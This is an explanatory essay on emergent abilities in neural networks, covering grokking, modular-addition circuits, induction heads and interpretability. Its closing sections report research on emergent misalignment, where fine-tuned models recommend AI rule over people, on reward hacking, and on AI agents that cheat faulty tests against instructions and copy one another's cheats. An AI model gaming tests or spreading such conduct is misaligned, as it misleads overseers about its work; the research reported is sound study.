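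Three-digit addition illustrates the difference. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so one network could store the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs. Another could add digit by digit and carry, which takes only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Both would answer every problem correctly, but only the second has the kind of compressed description that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require. An investigator could look for such a description by checking the network's internal signals for a carry, or by testing whether the method extends to longer numbers. On Abbott's definition, the ability to add is emergent in both networks, because both implement something a person can define without mentioning weights.

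Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. Boiling water has a single control variable, temperature, but "scale" in AI can mean a huge body of text, billions of weights individually adjusted in training, or both. A gas develops its large-scale properties from simple interactions, whereas a language network takes in structured information from human writing, so some of the order in its behaviour was already in the text. They call these two cases "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" emergence. They accept that knowledge-in systems, in which they include flocks of birds, can have genuine emergent properties, but insist that anyone making claims about such systems identify both the large-scale property and the mechanism that produces it.

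Their most interesting candidate doesn't involve a change of scale. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and its internal signals contained information about which squares were occupied. A record of the board would compress the list of moves, because different sequences can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The board is also a closed description of the game, since the position, the player to move and the next move determine the following position.

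The game has a closed description, but the network may not use it. The researchers who trained OthelloGPT altered its internal signals for particular squares, and its predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is the right kind of test, since a signal can carry information about the board without affecting the output. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell nevertheless consider the causal evidence weak, and cite later work suggesting that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb. If so, its description of the board is less compact than it first appeared, and the case for emergence by their standard is weaker, even though the network predicts legal moves just as accurately.

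## Abilities that form during AI training

In a training run, the state is the list of a network's weights and the rule is the update step, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and then moves the weights slightly to lower it. In symbols,

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηuₜ

where wₜ is the list of weights after t steps, uₜ is the direction that the training program computes from the data, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The factor 1 − ηλ is called weight decay. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that the data never pushed would shrink to 37 per cent of its starting size in 1,000 steps.

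Most training programs also keep running averages of earlier steps. These belong in the state, as velocity does in Newtonian mechanics. Many programs use a random batch of data at each step, so the order of the data matters too. Given the initial weights and the order of the data, the rule determines the whole run, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

A network's ability to add after training step 5,000 depends only on its weights at that step. The ability is therefore static relative to this underlying model, although writing out an answer is a separate run. The ability's late or sudden appearance is a dynamic property, because it depends on the weights at more than one step.

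### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap round after 96 as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

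The network got nearly all the training problems right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On problems it had not seen, it showed little sign of progress until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late generalization "grokking". The loss on the unseen problems, a continuous measure, kept rising until about step 100,000 before beginning its final fall, so grokking isn't a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

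The delay depends on the amount of training data. To generalize on a table for combining permutations of five objects, the networks needed about 25 to 30 per cent of the entries. Near that limit, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With a larger share of the table, accuracy on unseen problems lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

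### How a network adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from the weights what one such network had learned. The network had a single layer and added two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one update step per epoch.

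The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It multiplies and combines these to obtain the cosine and sine of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
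3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest score wins.

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the correct answer and two wrong ones score as follows if all five count equally:

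| Frequency | c = 37 | c = 38 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

One frequency would not be enough to separate the answers reliably. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, because the two answers are 8 apart and 14 × 8 is one less than 113. At frequencies 35 and 52 the wrong answer scores much lower, so the total across frequencies separates the two clearly.

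Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its performance much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten internal signals that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 from random guessing. These interventions are better evidence than the regular patterns in the weights alone, since a network can contain a pattern without using it.

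### Progress before the jump

Knowing the five frequencies let Nanda and colleagues go back through the training run and measure how much the network was already using them. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies contribute to the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are taken out. The run divides into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
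|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, the network answers the training pairs correctly without the five frequencies, so removing them does not hurt its performance. During circuit formation, it still answers those pairs correctly but relies increasingly on the rotations. Accuracy does not reveal this change for 8,000 epochs. The rotations are largely in place by the end of this phase, but the memorized answers still interfere with the scores for unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumps when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

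The two measures rose and fell fairly smoothly, but nobody could have used them to forecast the jump the first time, because their definitions require the five frequencies, which the researchers found by examining the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

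### Constituents or the training rule

The account of the finished network explains its ability to add by what the weights do and how they fit together, just as the arrangement of carbon atoms explains a diamond's hardness. This is a constituent explanation, of the kind Weinberg calls petty reductionism. The inference from weights to ability is unusually well supported here, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums.

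The explanation of the three phases also relies on the training rule. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than computing them by rotation, so weight decay favours the rotations once both are available. This explains why the network shifts from stored answers to rotations, but not when. It also doesn't cover every case. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, but the network in Power and colleagues' division experiment generalized with weight decay switched off. The noise from its random training batches may have acted as a restraint.

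Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offer a more general explanation in *Omnigrok*. They compared losses at different overall sizes of the weights. The training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, while the loss on unseen problems is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorize quickly but take a long time to shrink them into the range where it generalizes. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data and has no neurons. They suggest that grokking may occur whenever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This suggestion is closer to one of Anderson's broad generalizations than to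 an account of particular constituents.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a mathematical proof that the solution with sines and cosines maximizes the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given overall size. Like the variational principle in chemistry, the proof identifies the best arrangement without following changes over time, so it helps explain which solution training reaches but not when. The number of frequencies in the solution also depends on the network's design. One-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for numbers modulo 113, while those with attention used far fewer.

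Nobody could derive the five specific frequencies from the task and the update step alone. Multiplying every number by 8 keeps correct sums correct, because 8a + 8b = 8(a + b), and it turns a wave of frequency 14 into a wave of frequency 1. A similar relabelling can turn any of the frequencies into any other. Since the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, neither the task nor the update step favours 14 over 1. The random initial weights and the random choice of training pairs determine which frequencies the network uses, much as a small disturbance determines the direction of Anderson's ferroelectric crystal. The choice of frequencies therefore falls under Weinberg's exemption for historical accidents.

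Researchers may need a new concept even to find the constituent explanation. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, and researchers who looked for waves in those networks found all frequencies present, with no apparent order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Every number from 1 to 6, for example, is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents 2 and 3. When researchers order the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they find only a few frequencies in the same weights and can see that the network multiplies by adding exponents. They needed this new ordering even though they already knew all the weights, as Anderson would have expected.

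### Induction heads

Language networks learn a more widely useful ability early in training, which is to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They do this with attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two such heads in different layers. The earlier head labels each token with the token before it. The later one, called an induction head, finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that came next there. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a stored list of phrases.

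Networks with more than one layer form these heads abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the networks become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues measure this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then levels off at nearly the same value in networks of different sizes. The change is large enough to appear as a bump in the overall training loss.

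Olsson and colleagues altered networks to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the two could appear together without one causing the other. A one-layer network cannot normally form an induction head, because the circuit requires two attention heads in sequence. The researchers changed the design so that a single head could compare the current token with the one before each earlier token. One-layer networks then acquired in-context learning, and deeper networks acquired it sooner than before. Removing induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large networks is weaker and mainly correlational, because the researchers could not remove the heads there.

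*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents evidence that a burst of unusual text did not cause the sudden change. The training examples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over the whole run, and the heads still developed when the researchers hid 95 per cent of the examples in the window where the transition occurs. The data's influence therefore builds up steadily, even though the circuit forms abruptly.

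*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest to a derivation from the training rule, though for a simplified network and task. It describes the training run with 19 quantities instead of all the weights. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster. In this setting, the three quantities come close to a closed description, because knowing the rest would hardly improve a prediction of how the head forms.

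*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers understand fairly well how induction heads work, but not when and why they form in networks trained on natural language.

### Different seeds, different abilities

A random seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights and, usually, the order of its training data. If two networks have the same design, data and update rule but different seeds, one may acquire an ability that the other never does.

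Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, networks that could add the longer numbers and networks that mostly could not. The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure based on loss, so exact-match scoring did not cause them.

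This suggests another way a smooth trend can look like a jump. Suppose the chance that training succeeds at six increasing sizes is 5, 15, 35, 60, 85 and 95 per cent. A laboratory that trains one network of each size has about a one in four chance of seeing three failures followed by three successes, and it would probably report a threshold between the third and fourth sizes. Another laboratory might see the first success one size earlier. Each jump is real for the networks tested, since each network either has the ability or lacks it, but there is no special size at which the ability appears. Where results depend on the seed, someone applying the 2022 definition of an emergent ability would have to specify how often networks of each size acquire the ability.

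Zhao and colleagues did find a true threshold at a smaller scale. One-layer networks failed on the longer sums with every random seed, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Beyond that minimum, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

Training a large language network many times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 networks, reset the last layer to random values 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the networks with half a billion weights split into two groups, one that produced valid multiple-choice answers and one that failed to. All the networks with 1.5 billion weights succeeded. General loss on the training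 text showed no such split, so a forecaster could not have used it to tell the two groups apart. The experiment shows that random seeds can matter in language networks, but resetting one layer is a much smaller change than training from scratch.

The seed can also affect when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia networks, whose weights were saved at points throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. On a test of repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller networks never succeeded. All ten networks at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, succeeded, but at different training steps. Larger networks succeeded sooner on average.

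In each case the ability appeared when several attention heads began to attend to the relevant places in the text. To test whether this change caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first saved copy of the model that had the ability and imposed them on the copy before it. The earlier copy could then do the task, with nothing else in it changed.

Their experiments with artificial tasks suggest why the timing is so irregular. In one task, each output depends on whether three particular bits out of 16 contain an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A network therefore gets little guidance until it attends to all three, so its loss stays almost flat and then drops. Small differences in the initial weights can determine which output the network learns first and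 how long the loss stays flat before each drop. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

In other cases the data allow more than one solution. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, so both groups had learned a consistent rule from the same kind of data.

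This is consistent with supervenience, since networks with different abilities also have different weights. But without the initial state, the most anyone could derive from the training rule is the probability that a network of a given size will have the ability by a given step. So far, researchers have estimated these probabilities mainly by training many networks and counting how many have the ability.

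### Explaining large networks from their weights

A network that adds modulo 113 has one task and a few hundred neurons. In a large language network, a single neuron often contributes to many unrelated tasks, so researchers instead look for features, patterns of activity that often match a recognizable concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the parts of a network that process each token separately. The substitute uses millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers can then graph how the active features lead from a prompt to an answer.

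*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the network answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the network answered "Sacramento". The Texas step was therefore part of how the network reached its answer, although the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

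The share of behaviour that this work explains depends on what one counts:

- In an 18-layer test network, the substitute chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

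The substitute's answer matches the model's 50 per cent of the time, which is a measure of how well the features work on their own as a higher-level description. For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the substitute missed on each prompt, so the answer always matches. That match is exact but uninformative, because the correction for one prompt does not carry over to another. A better test is to alter a feature and check whether the effects are as predicted. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

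The method fails completely on some prompts. It takes the network's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the network predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues had explained three years before. When the network picks 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter of the right option, but not how it recognized that option. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, the features captured almost none of the activity.

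Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. They often have to group features by hand, so the researchers supply some of the higher-level description themselves.

Addition in a large network can be compared directly with addition in the small one. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features that respond to a 6 and a 9 in the last digits and promote answers ending in 5, and others that estimate the rough size of the total. Ameisen and colleagues describe several rules of thumb working together instead of one coherent procedure. Other researchers have found signs of rotation in large networks too, with numbers represented by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts partly describe the same method.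 If so, the large network's procedure may have a shorter description than the feature-by-feature account, but nobody has yet written it out in full.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and still found a gap between what networks do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as networks grow. In their summary, people specify how networks learn but not what they learn. The update rule is short and completely known, but researchers have to discover the mechanisms it produces one at a time.

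### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning briefly trains an already trained network further, usually for a narrow purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that it can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the fine-tuned network's answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI rule over people, and others gave harmful advice. The original network gave almost no misaligned answers.

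A control experiment showed that the flawed code alone did not cause the broad misbehaviour. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant's code was the same but the misbehaviour did not appear. The misbehaving network had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without a warning.

Later work found internal features that fit this interpretation. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active was normally associated with quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original network produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned network reduced them. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a similar direction of activity in a smaller open network.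 Removing it also reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on different data, which suggests several kinds of narrow training lead to the same internal change.

These are constituent explanations, and the interventions make them fairly strong. They don't explain why training changes a general trait when a narrow change would fit the examples as well. Turner, Soligo and colleagues suggested an answer that resembles the account of grokking. They could limit a network's misbehaviour to one topic only by penalizing changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The general change achieved a lower loss for the same overall change in the weights, so ordinary training found it first. As with the sines and cosines, the argument explains why training favours one solution once researchers know the alternatives, but they could not have used it to predict that a general trait would be among them.

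Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied networks that learned reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. According to the online summary *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, misalignment scores rose on all the evaluations at once, at about the point where hacking began to succeed. A blog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes the researchers' finding that they could prevent the wider misalignment by adding a single line to the instructions that told the network reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. They hypothesize that text from pretraining had associated cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the added line broke the association. This agrees with Betley's control experiment, in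 which a legitimate reason for the code had a similar effect.

### Cheating among connected agents

Behaviour can also spread between networks whose weights stay fixed, if each works in an environment that the others change. This is close to Abbott's stigmergic emergence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this spread in 17 experiments with AI agents, which are language networks that can use tools such as a file editor. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified and prohibited special tricks to pass the tests. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test.

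Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna network, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In small teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

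The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on a problem for five rounds. It saw the programs that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether they had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest work. In some networks an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, as on a triangular lattice, and in others the links were random. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings that the test was faulty.

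When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in the random networks and 26 per cent in the clustered ones, although the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.
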